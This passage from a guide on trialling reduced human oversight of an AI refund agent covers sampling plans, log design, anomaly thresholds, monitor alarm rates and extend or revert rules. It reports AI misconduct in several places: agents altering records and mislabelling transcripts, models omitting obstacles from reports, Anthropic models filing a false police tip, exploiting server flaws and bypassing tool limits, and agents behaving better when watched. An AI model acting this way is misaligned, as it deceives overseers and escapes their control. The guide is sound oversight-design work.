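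The formulas describe an endless production line, but Mayureesawan found in simulations that they are very accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items, and the trial has 6,000. The formulas also assume that the inspector catches and corrects every error in the checked items, which is easier to do with a faulty part than with money a customer has already spent.

Dodge also assumed a stable error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without this assumption the plan still guarantees a limit, but a higher one. With i = 100 clean refunds and f = 10% sampling, the limit rises from 1.1% to 8.2% by the formula in Hryniewicz's survey, (1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f + i). The worst case occurs when a process makes no errors during full inspection and only errors during sampling. Hryniewicz reports that critics consider this hardly realistic, since it would take an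 "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. An agent that behaves better when its actions need approval would come somewhat closer to this case, which is another reason to hide the current stage from the agent.

Returning to full inspection after a single error causes frequent switching, which Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed going back only if a second defect turns up within a set number of further items. That rule suits material errors, but after a critical error the retailer should return to approval at once.

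Dodge's plan is a good way to run a permanent tier. It is less suitable as a replacement for the trial, because it has no end date and never requires a person to decide whether the agent should keep its freedom.

### Using what the retailer already believes

None of these methods use what the retailer knew before the trial, such as how simple a payment rule is or how well it did in tests. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible error rate and updating those probabilities as results come in.

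Strigini (2025) uses an aviation example to show why such beliefs matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger flying on a new model then accepts a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the unsafe 10%. The retailer might likewise be 90% sure that its payment rules work but see a 10% chance of a flaw that misdirects 1% of refunds. The average risk that a refund is misdirected would then be 0.1%, twice the critical-error limit.

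A flaw that large would soon show up, so 600 clean refunds lower the estimated chance of the flaw from 10% to about 0.03%. But if the flaw affects only one refund in 10,000, the same 600 refunds lower that chance only to 9.5%.

In practice nobody can list every possible flaw and give each a probability. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for only a few beliefs and assuming the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, which Bishop and colleagues apply to self-driving vehicles, the assessor states only the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. After T clean actions, the probability that the next M will also be clean is:

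[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + M)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Here q is the failure rate if there is a fault. The method uses whichever q gives the lowest answer, so the true probability is at least as high, provided that P is justified. From the values Bishop and colleagues publish, the retailer can work out how strong its prior belief must be after a trial of 6,000 refunds without a critical error:

| Period that should stay free of critical errors, with 95% confidence | Prior belief needed in a system with no such fault |
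|---|---|
| 240 refunds, about a day | 7% |
| 1,200 refunds, six days | 50% |
| 6,000 refunds, 30 days | 82% |
| 30,000 refunds, 150 days | 92% |

So a clean month supports confidence in another clean month only if the retailer was already 82% sure. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief can be plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for systems that depend heavily on machine learning. A rule that pays only the card used for the order might justify that belief once testers have tried to get around it, but the agent's own judgement would not. Bishop and colleagues also describe a version for complex systems, in which the assessor believes only that the failure rate is below some very small number.

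The method suits a gradual release, since each clean period justifies a longer one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to airliners. Flight tests justify the first six months with a small fleet, and that record then justifies the next six months with a larger one. However, the same evidence covers fewer days as volume grows. If the retailer's volume doubles, it will process 30,000 refunds in 75 days instead of 150.

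Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation holds only if neither the system nor its use changes, and that a single mishap removes all confidence that the system is free of faults. The method is useful to the retailer mainly because someone has to write down how much of the case for the looser tier rests on prior belief rather than on the trial.

### When every feasible trial is too short

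The number of clean actions a trial needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. At 200 fully checked actions a day, trials for rarer harms soon become too long to be practical.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean actions needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 41 years |

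As a quick test, the retailer can multiply the highest acceptable error rate by the number of actions it could check in the longest trial it would run. If the result is below three, even a trial with no errors can't show that the agent meets that rate.

Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. Someone who was already 90% sure that the vehicle was 100 times safer than human drivers would still need 69 million miles without a fatality.

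Western civil aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, but for design faults they require proof of good development practice rather than statistical evidence. Bishop and colleagues prefer the approach of the British nuclear regulator, which asks for evidence of good engineering and also for independent checks that include statistical testing.

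An organisation can often limit the harm from an AI agent's mistakes instead of trying to prove that the mistakes are rare. The retailer does this by capping refunds at 100 dollars. Changes to customers' bank details still need approval, and no practical trial could justify anything looser. If the retailer handles ten such changes a day and could accept one wrong change in 10,000, a trial would have to run for more than eight years without an error to show that the agent meets that standard.

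## Recording and reviewing anomalies

The retailer can show that critical errors are rare only if about 6,000 refunds pass without one and its records would have revealed any that occurred. The evidence therefore depends on what the log contains and who reads it.

### What the log contains

The table shows a log entry for one refund. A customer used a voucher to buy a 60-dollar jacket for 45 dollars, then returned it.

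| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and tier | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions; trial tier | Deployment system |
| Request | Customer wants a refund for a jacket | Shop's message system |
| Proposed action | Refund 60 dollars | Agent's call to the payment tool |
| Tools used | Order record found; voucher lookup timed out | Gateway between the agent and its tools |
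| Monitor verdict | No flag, monitor version 3 | Monitor |
| Human decision | None | Review queue |
| Executed action | 60 dollars paid to the customer's card | Payment system |
| Outcome | 15 dollars too much | Accounts staff, 19 days later |
| Later reversal | None; the customer keeps the money | Accounts staff |
| Agent's own account | "Refunded the jacket in full" | Agent |

The monitor missed the error because it compares refunds with the order price, which did not include the voucher. Staff learned the true outcome almost three weeks later, so the log has to accept late additions. Each addition needs the date the event happened and the date the retailer found out. The gap between them shows how long errors stay hidden. Jarmak recommends recording the same two dates in agents' memory systems, though the recommendation is based on practitioners' advice rather than measurements.

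The log needs separate fields for the proposed action and the executed action, filled in by separate systems. Jarmak once built an approval queue for decisions an agent was not allowed to make alone. An audit found that some scripts let actions through when a component was missing, so the system could report that approval existed while an action bypassed the person meant to approve it. The retailer can look for such gaps by checking each evening that every payment has a log entry and treating any payment without one as an anomaly.

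Matching records is harder when they sit in several places. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging among the barriers to good monitoring. Another barrier is that the correct answers needed to judge an AI system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The report, written for NIST after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, collects problems and open questions and does not prescribe a log format. For the refund agent, one reference number shared by the order, warehouse and payment systems solves most of the fragmentation. Correct answers are still hard to get, because few customers complain about receiving 15 dollars too much.

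### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent needs permission to request payments but should not be able to change or delete log entries. Anthropic has published case studies of misaligned agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts. A well-meaning agent can also damage a log, for example by deleting the only evidence of a double payment when asked to clear up duplicate refund requests.

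The retailer therefore has the payment system and the other tools write the entries, in a store where entries can be added but not changed. Jarmak recommends this kind of store for raw records, with summaries kept separately so that staff can rebuild them. In one of Jarmak's examples, a summary of a software investigation records that an old component will remain for one more release, but omits that one service still needs it when engineers undo an update. Anyone who later uses the summary to decide whether to remove the component gets a confident but incomplete answer. A daily summary of "200 refunds paid, no problems" would likewise omit the voucher timeout.

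The agent's own account belongs in the log, but only as a record of what the agent reported. OpenAI noted in the GPT-6.2 system card that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles. A report can omit an obstacle and still be true. For example, "Refunded the jacket in full" is true, but a reviewer would learn about the timeout only from the gateway's record. The retailer can measure such omissions by comparing failed tool calls with the agent's accounts. If 40 lookups fail in a week and the agent mentions 31 of them, the other nine count as anomalies.

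A log this complete also contains personal information. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues list the conflict as unresolved. Jarmak recommends restricting and recording access to the raw log, removing sensitive fields, and deleting any summaries based on entries that the organisation has to erase. The retailer can store order numbers instead of names and card numbers. Jarmak found no evidence for any particular retention period, but the retailer should keep the entries at least until customers have had time to complain and it has made its decision.

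### Anomaly classes and thresholds

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates the severity of an agent's failure by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurred. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative and does not validate them. For single refunds, reversibility separates the classes best, because the agent acts with the same independence throughout the trial and the cap limits each loss.

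Blocked attempts and near misses are anomalies that cause no harm. In a blocked attempt, a control refuses an action that the agent was not allowed to take. In a near miss, the action was permitted but wrong, and the monitor or a person caught it in time. Both belong in the class they would have reached if nothing had stopped them, with a separate count for each. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a person, so staff learn of the attempt even though it failed.

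| Class | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | Unrecoverable payment to a stranger | 1 |
| Blocked critical attempt | Payment system refuses a card not used for the order | 2 |
| Material error | 40 dollars paid when the customer was owed 25 | More than 2 in 1,260 randomly reviewed refunds |
| Material near miss | Monitor holds the same refund before payment | More than 0.5% of all refunds |
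| Minor anomaly | Agent does not mention a failed lookup | More than 29 in a week |

Critical errors need to be counted because the trial is too short to measure their rate. The figure of 6,000 refunds assumes no critical errors, so after even one, the trial no longer shows that the agent is within its limit.

The threshold for blocked attempts depends on how well the retailer has tested the payment rule that blocks them. A rule that has passed 60 varied tests could still fail in up to about 5% of attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one payment reaches a stranger is about 40% over ten attempts and 10% over two. The log should also record the cause of each attempt, because some may come from customers trying to trick the agent.

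Material errors should be judged by their rate, because the retailer accepts a few of them and their number grows with volume. The retailer chooses the test that allows two errors in 1,260 reviews, which is 42 reviews a day for 30 days. The agent's estimated error rate of 0.35% and the monitor's catch rate of 70% imply about 15 near misses in the same period. More than 30 would suggest that the agent makes about twice as many mistakes as expected, even if customers never notice.

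For minor anomalies, the retailer watches the trend. If the shadow phase averaged 20 a week, and anomalies keep occurring independently at the same rate, about 2% of weeks will have more than 29 by chance. One such week in a month-long trial would not be very surprising, but two in a row would be.

Participants in the NIST workshops also asked for thresholds that trigger a review or corrective action. One said it was unclear what people were meant to do after detecting an anomaly, so the trial plan should state the response to crossing each threshold.

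### Fixing the rules before the trial

Suppose the clerk finds a third material error on day 25. The operations manager, who wants to keep the looser tier, suggests calling it minor because the customer was only four dollars short. Reclassifying it would turn a test that allows two errors into one that allows three. For an agent exactly at the 0.5% limit, the chance of passing would rise from 5% to 13%. If the plan already classes any difference above one dollar as material, the manager cannot reclassify the error after seeing the result.

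Different people applying the rules must also reach the same answer. Suppose two employees classify 100 old anomalies. Both call 85 minor and 5 material, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90%, but they would agree on 82% by chance because each calls 90 minor. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement. Jarmak uses the same figures to show why raw agreement can be misleading. Of the 15 anomalies that at least one employee considers material, they agree on only 5. If the retailer gets a result like this, it should rewrite its definitions before the trial.

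If an event fits none of the definitions, the retailer puts it in the most severe plausible class until someone has investigated. The retailer can make a rule stricter during the trial if it discovers a new danger, but it has to wait until the next trial to relax one.

The team that runs the agent is often also the team that wants less oversight. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. At the retailer, an accounts employee who does not report to the operations manager classifies the anomalies, using the raw log without the manager's summary. The clerk knows refunds better but may also have a stake in the result, since a successful trial would end the clerk's current job. The clerk therefore decides only what to do with each held refund.

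The accounts employee also needs authority to use the stop switch. A small company with no independent department could ask another team or an outside accountant to do this job.

### The daily alarm load

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of its 200 daily refunds wrong, or one a day. A monitor that catches 70% of errors flags 0.7 of them a day on average. If it also wrongly flags 2% of correct refunds, that adds about 4 flags a day. The clerk therefore receives about 4.7 flags a day, of which about 15% are real errors, and the monitor misses 0.3 errors a day.

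| Agent's error rate | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real errors | Missed errors per day | Average time for a 10% sample to find a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 3% | 0.06 | 167 days |
| 0.35% | 4.5 | 11% | 0.21 | 48 days |
| 0.5% | 4.7 | 15% | 0.3 | 33 days |
| 2% | 6.7 | 42% | 1.2 | 8 days |

At three minutes each, 4.7 flags take the clerk about 14 minutes. Staying attentive is harder, because most flags are false alarms and the share of real ones falls as the agent improves. Jarmak advises teams to convert false-alarm rates into expected numbers of cases before choosing how sensitive a monitor should be. At a rate of 1%, a million correct actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

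The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the monitor works. If the catch rate fell by half, to 35%, the clerk would receive about 4.3 flags a day instead of 4.7. That drop would be too small to notice amid normal daily variation, even though missed errors would more than double.

Flags are still a sensible way to direct a clerk's attention. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases a monitor selected. This improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used staged cases of agents misbehaving covertly, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary mistakes.

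### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

Reviewing flagged cases shows how many were false alarms, but not what errors the monitor missed. Jarmak therefore wants reviewers to check a sample of unflagged cases too, and to record which version of the monitor produced each verdict.

If the monitor misses 0.3 errors a day, reviewing a 10% sample of unflagged refunds will find one about every 33 days. Over a 30-day trial, the monitor will miss about nine errors, and the sample has a 41% chance of finding none of them. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the monitor misses little. Reviewing 42 refunds a day would find a missed error about every 15 days.

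The sample gives only a rough estimate of the monitor's catch rate. At a true rate of 70%, the monitor would catch 21 errors in a typical month. If the 10% sample contained one missed error, the retailer would infer about ten missed errors in total and a catch rate of 68%. Two missed errors in the sample would imply a rate of 51%, and none would imply 100%. The tests with seeded faults remain the better measure, as long as the faults resemble real errors.

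Jarmak also recommends that the unflagged sample include the types of case where the monitor is likely to fail, not only easy ones. Suppose 15 of the 195 unflagged refunds each day involve vouchers. Over 30 days, the clerk reviews 300 voucher refunds and 300 others, and finds four errors, all in the voucher group. At that rate, the 450 voucher refunds in the period would contain about six errors, so the estimated error rate for all 5,850 unflagged refunds is about 0.1%, below the 0.5% limit. The raw rate of 4 in 600, or 0.67%, is above the limit only because vouchers make up a much larger share of the sample than of all unflagged refunds.

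Shifting reviews towards voucher refunds finds more errors for the same work, but it weakens the evidence about ordinary refunds. Three hundred reviews of ordinary refunds with no errors can rule out only an error rate above about 1% among them. The retailer should therefore keep its random sample at full size and review extra voucher refunds in addition.

### How often to read the log

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

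The people affected could not have reported the problem. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. Similarly, the retailer cannot rely on customers to report that they received too much money.

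A search for broken rules might also have missed the tip. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, making purchases and sending anything destructive. But no instruction stopped it from filling in and sending an ordinary form, according to a company statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The retailer therefore keeps a list of the actions it expects from the agent and counts anything else as an anomaly, even if no rule forbids it.

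The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another case, in which Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A log of only the model's intended action would not have shown these submissions.

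Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw on the server and used it to finish the calculation. Reviewers who check only whether tasks succeed would see nothing wrong with such a run. Reviewers should search for tasks that succeeded after a refusal or an error, such as two $60 refunds on one order after the payment system rejected a single $120 refund.

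Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police said their safeguards had limited the tip's effect but did not make it less serious. Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred, while the police were also concerned with what the model had done. Under the retailer's rules, the tip would be a near miss, classed by what could have happened if the spam filter had let it through.

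Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration said AI companies must now notify affected parties of such incidents.

The case did not involve a trial of looser oversight, but a similar delay would defeat the purpose of the retailer's trial. In 72 days the agent would issue 14,400 refunds, more than twice the number in the trial, and the retailer could have removed the approval queue before anyone noticed a problem. An error can go unnoticed for as long as the gap between two reviews, so the more serious classes need more frequent reviews.

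| What staff check | How often |
|---|---|
| Refunds that the monitor holds | Within four hours |
| Ledger, blocked attempts and payments without a log entry | Every day |
| Random sample of refunds | Every day |
| Unexpected actions, successes after a refusal, and the trend in minor anomalies | Every week |

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, including whether dates or events should determine it. The retailer needs both scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events, because a new kind of error may have happened before without anyone recognising it. When its accounts staff discover the voucher error on day 19, they can search the log back to the first day for every refund in which the voucher lookup failed. Anthropic did a similar search after earlier incidents, when it scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet,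 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

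## Extending the trial, finalising the change or going back

By day 30 the retailer has counted the errors in each class, and someone has to decide what to do about them. If nobody has decided by the end date, the clerk goes back to approving every refund.

### The decision table

| What has happened | Decision |
|---|---|
| The trial has lasted 30 days and included a month-end, staff have checked enough refunds, errors are within their limits, customers have had two more weeks to complain, and every control has passed a fresh test | Finalise |
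| Quiet days have left too few refunds or reviews, or complaints may still arrive | Extend |
| Minor anomalies or material near misses have crossed their threshold, and staff know why | Extend |
| The same has happened, but nobody knows why | Revert |
| The agent has made a critical error, a second blocked critical attempt, or a third material error in the 1,260 reviews | Revert at once |
| A control has failed, or nobody has time to review | Revert at once |
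| Someone has changed the agent or a control | Restart |

After a critical error, the retailer puts the clerk back in charge of approvals within the hour, because it can't tell that day whether the error was a rare accident or the first of many. The trial doesn't have to end, because even an agent with a critical error rate one-tenth of the 0.05% limit has a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 6,000 refunds.

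Material near misses are less urgent. If the monitor catches 70% of wrong refunds and has held 30, about 13 others have gone through. That is 0.2% of all refunds, below the 0.5% limit. The retailer can carry on if it knows what caused the increase, such as a supplier's new product codes. If it doesn't, the number of wrong refunds may keep growing.

If the clerk is ill and nobody can step in, new refunds have to wait, because the trial would otherwise continue with no sample and nobody to act on the monitor's flags.

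### Extension or restart

During an extension, the retailer gathers more evidence about the same agent and controls, so every earlier refund still counts, including the wrong ones. If engineers change the agent or a control, the count restarts at zero. Refunds that the clerk approves between the old count and the new one are not included in either.

A restart takes longer than an extension, so the team running the trial may be tempted to explain a failure away. Drug makers have faced the same temptation with failed laboratory tests. BioPharm International describes "testing into compliance", in which a manufacturer tests a batch repeatedly until one sample passes and then accepts it. The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells manufacturers in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) not to blame the laboratory unless an investigation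 has clearly established a laboratory cause. Otherwise, the manufacturer should carry out a full investigation, following a procedure it set in advance and covering other batches that may have the same fault. For the retailer, this means a payment to a stranger stays in the count unless staff can show that, for example, the bank misdirected it.

Deleting errors once their cause has been fixed is a subtler way to get the same result. Suppose the engineers fix the voucher fault on day 20, remove the voucher errors from the record and keep the other 4,000 refunds. If they did this after every failure, any agent would eventually have a clean record.

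Errors may rise because the agent has got worse, but Weber and Taneja distinguish this from a change in how the expert works and a change in the criteria for judging the output. If the clerk starts counting missing postage as an error in the third week, the retailer should apply the new definition to the earlier refunds too. It needn't restart the trial, because the agent and controls haven't changed.

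The retailer also needs evidence that a repair worked before restarting the trial. Under the US military inspection standard *MIL-STD-1916*, a supplier under tightened inspection returns to normal inspection only after correcting the cause of the defects and having five batches in a row accepted. The retailer could require five days under approval without a repeat of the fault.

A change that only tightens a limit, such as lowering the cap from 100 to 80 dollars, arguably doesn't require restarting the trial. However, the retailer should test the new cap against split refunds before keeping the old count.

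### What an extension costs

A clean trial needs 5,990 refunds to show that the critical error rate is below 0.05%. If one error has occurred, the retailer needs a number n at which an agent exactly at the limit would make no more than one error only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With p = 0.0005, n is about 9,490, so after one critical error in 6,000 refunds the agent must complete 3,490 more without another. This takes 18 days.

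Much of this time overlaps with the two-week wait for complaints, during which the agent keeps working. The decision moves from day 44 to day 48, plus any days spent back under approval. If the clerk keeps reviewing 42 refunds a day instead of the 20 planned for the permanent tier, that adds about 20 hours of work over the 18 days. About four wrong refunds will get past the monitor in that time, costing at most 400 dollars.

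The extension also makes a bad agent more likely to pass. An agent whose critical error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of making no critical errors in the first 6,000 refunds. It has a 15% chance of making exactly one, and then a 17% chance of making no more in the next 3,490. The extension therefore adds about 2.6 percentage points to its chance of passing, for a total of 7.6%. For an agent with a tenth of that error rate, the extension raises the chance of passing from 74% to 93%.

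The retailer could go on extending in this way, allowing one more error in total each time.

| Extensions allowed | Refunds needed if it uses them all | Days | Agent at the limit passes | Agent ten times better passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 30 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 9,490 | 48 | 7.6% | 93% |
| 2 | 12,590 | 63 | 9.4% | 98% |
| 3 | 15,510 | 78 | 10.7% | 99% |

The first extension helps the good agent far more than the bad one, but the third helps both about equally. With no cap on extensions, an agent exactly at the limit would eventually pass, though it might take a very long time.

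If the retailer plans for one extension from the start, it can keep the risk of passing an agent at the error limit to 5%. It first judges the agent after 7,000 refunds, on day 35, and passes it if there has been no critical error. If there has been one, the trial continues to 10,350 refunds, on day 52. An agent ten times better than the limit passes 91% of the time. The first decision comes five days later than it would without a planned extension, which seems acceptable. The plan should set the number and length of extensions before the trial starts, and one is enough here.

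### Restarts and repeated tests

Restarting a trial creates the same problem. If the engineers' repairs don't help, each new trial gives an agent at the limit another 5% chance of passing, so its chance of passing at least one of three trials is 14%.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated testing leads to false promotions. An AI model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that predicts forest types, up to eight per round. Several rules for deciding which changes to keep used the same test cases in every round. The researchers counted a kept change as a false promotion if it brought no improvement on 50,000 cases that none of the rules had used.

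With 2,000 test cases, the worst rule made 89 false promotions over 30 runs, or 20.7% of all its promotions. The researchers' method, REUSE, made none. It divides a fixed error budget among all the decisions that could arise, and reports to the model proposing changes only which proposal passed, if any. REUSE promoted about three changes per run, compared with 14 for the worst rule. Its final improvement of 7.02 percentage points still almost equalled the best result of 7.04. Splitting the budget equally among all 1,600 possible tests also prevented false promotions, but so few changes passed that the improvement was only 2.35 points.

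The false promotions did little lasting damage in this experiment, and the rule with the best result made 75 of them. A wrongly promoted refund agent would lose real money, so the retailer has more reason to avoid false promotions.

The retailer can divide its 5% risk between trials in a similar way. One part of the REUSE formula assigns half of the risk budget to the first round, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. With this split, the first trial would need about 7,380 refunds without a critical error, which would take 37 days. A second trial after a restart would need about 9,570, which would take 48 days. That is a long wait if the engineers have fixed the fault. If the fault is well understood, the retailer might reasonably allow one restart of the normal length and accept a total risk of about 10%.

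A restarted trial at least uses new refunds, so engineers can't have tuned the agent to the cases that test it.

### Published rules for moving up and down

Three published designs set the thresholds in different ways. *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), counts working cycles. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* calculates a trust score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's last 50 actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) combines minimum periods with accuracy targets.

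| Design | Moving to a looser tier | Moving to a stricter tier |
|---|---|---|
| Bara | At least 3, 5 or 8 cycles at the current tier, depending on the step; error rate below a threshold; no critical errors; enough reviewers for the next tier | At once after a critical error, two cycles in a row above the threshold, or a shortage of reviewers |
| AWS | Score at least five points above the new tier's floor for the whole 50-action window | At the tier's floor; at once if safety falls below its own minimum or the system detects an injected instruction |
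| Cloud Security Alliance | 4 weeks and over 95% accuracy before acting without approval; 8 weeks and over 99% for the top level; no critical incidents | Automatic at the top level after any significant incident |

The refund agent's move from full review to sampling matches Bara's five-cycle step, which takes ten weeks with the two-week cycles in Bara's example. Counting cycles doesn't account for volume, however. In ten weeks the refund agent would handle 14,000 refunds, while an agent that changes bank details ten times a day would make 700 changes. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and acknowledges that its numbers are estimates that still need calibration.

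Like the 95% threshold for unmodified approvals, the alliance's accuracy target for acting without approval is too loose for refunds.

In the AWS design, the "trusted" tier covers scores from 71 to 90, but an agent needs 76 to enter it and loses it at 71. If an agent's score drifted between 69 and 73, a single threshold at 71 would move the agent up and down every time the score crossed it, and staff would have to keep starting and stopping approvals. With separate thresholds, the agent moves down once and stays there until it holds a score of 76. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid repeatedly switching the heating on and off.

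The five-point gap is wide. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, so if it is the share of correct actions, one more error in 50 lowers the score by half a point, and it would take ten more errors to cross the gap through accuracy alone. This keeps the tier stable but makes the score poor at detecting rare mistakes. Fifty refunds are also only a quarter of a day's work, and 50 without an error can rule out only error rates above about 5.8%. The retailer would still need its own error limits. AWS avoids part of the problem with its separate minimum for safety, which good scores elsewhere can't offset.

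### When fast demotion wastes review

All three designs make it harder to gain freedom than to lose it. One objection is that demoting an agent immediately on a noisy signal punishes good agents and wastes reviewers' time. Suppose the retailer returned to full approval for a week after every material error in the sample. Even if only 0.1% of refunds were wrong, 72% of 30-day trials would include at least one such error, and each week of full approval would take more than 50 extra hours. If the retailer waited for a third error, it would interrupt only 13% of trials at that error rate.

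A similar dispute arose over the US military inspection standard MIL-STD-105D. A supplier earned reduced inspection after ten accepted batches in a row with few defects in total, and lost it after one batch with too many. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, considered the standard's switching rules too severe on acceptable work. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, Brown and Rutemiller calculated how the standard would perform with simpler switching rules. In one plan with an acceptable defect rate of 0.4%, the original rules rejected 5.3% of batches at exactly that rate, while the simpler rules rejected 3.2%. When the defect rate was three times as high, both rejected about 76%. Across the plans they studied, the simpler rules usually rejected bad batches about as often as the original ones did.

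Bara's requirement of two bad cycles in a row also reduces false alarms. If a good agent exceeds the threshold by chance in 5% of cycles, and the cycles are independent, it will exceed it in both cycles of a given pair only 0.25% of the time. But an agent that has got worse will keep working for another two-week cycle, handling 2,800 more refunds. That delay is acceptable for material errors such as small overpayments but far too long for critical ones such as payments to strangers, so the objection holds only for material errors.

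The retailer can also respond to errors without changing the tier. In Bara's invented example, a software team discovers a faulty test that its random sample had missed. The team raises the sample from 15% to 25% and keeps the agent at the same tier. For the refund agent, the clerk could respond to a second material error in the sample by reviewing 60 refunds a day instead of 42, with only the original random 42 counting towards the pass mark.

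### Sign-off and the written record

The Cloud Security Alliance wants an agent's technical owner, the security team and the business owner to agree before the agent may act without approval. For the top level of autonomy, a risk committee must also agree. Of the first three, only the security team is likely to be independent, because the other two are responsible for the agent or want the savings. At the retailer, the operations manager can propose making the change final, but the finance director decides, using the counts from the accounts employee who classified the anomalies. The director must be free to refuse, even if the retailer has already planned how to spend the savings.

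Bara wants a named person to answer for every AI output at every tier, because otherwise nobody has enough reason to keep checking. The clerk had that role while approving each refund, so the finalisation record has to name someone else.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds under 100 dollars, with the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Errors | No critical errors in 6,000 refunds; 1 material error in 1,260 random reviews; 14 material near misses |
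| Late outcomes | All complaints received by day 44 checked and linked to refunds |
| Controls | Monitor caught 36 of 50 new seeded faults on day 42; stop switch worked within a minute |
| Extensions and restarts | None |
| Decision | Finalise, signed and dated by the finance director |
| Owner from now on | Operations manager |
| Triggers for reversion | Listed, with the name of a person who can approve refunds |

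Jarmak advises teams to keep the underlying counts. Readers can also use the numbers to check the verdict. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a register in which an agent needs test results before it can change status, and a person must sign off its move into production. They tried it with six agents that handle personnel questions. One agent passed the first test with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated minimum was 0.90. A reader can see this only because the score appears beside the verdict.

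If the retailer extends or reverts instead, the record needs to include the reason, the cause if staff have found it, any earlier cases and the corrective steps. The FDA asks for much the same in investigation reports, and wants the manufacturer's quality unit to lead the investigation.

### Retiring the earlier controls

The retailer should first give up the oversight it can restore most easily. It can enlarge a random sample in a minute, but getting a clerk back from another department may take weeks. It should also make one change at a time.

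1. On the day of finalisation, the clerk's random sample falls from 42 refunds a day to 20.
2. For the next 30 days, the clerk does only other work that can stop within the hour. In their simulated demotion, Kang and Wang give an agent a similar 30-day grace period before they remove it.
3. After that, the clerk can take another job, provided that two other employees have practised approving refunds.
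4. The approval queue stays, because refunds above 100 dollars still use it.

The third step makes going back slower, and the retailer should work out by how much. If it takes a day to bring someone back, 200 refunds will be waiting. One person needs ten hours to approve a normal day's refunds, so the retailer trains two people, the second to clear the backlog.

People also lose skills they don't use. In Bara's example, a developer admits they haven't written a test from scratch in three months, and the team schedules some work without AI. The retailer could have each trained employee decide 20 refunds a month without seeing the agent's proposal. At five minutes per refund, this would take each employee an hour and 40 minutes a month.

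### Monitoring after finalisation

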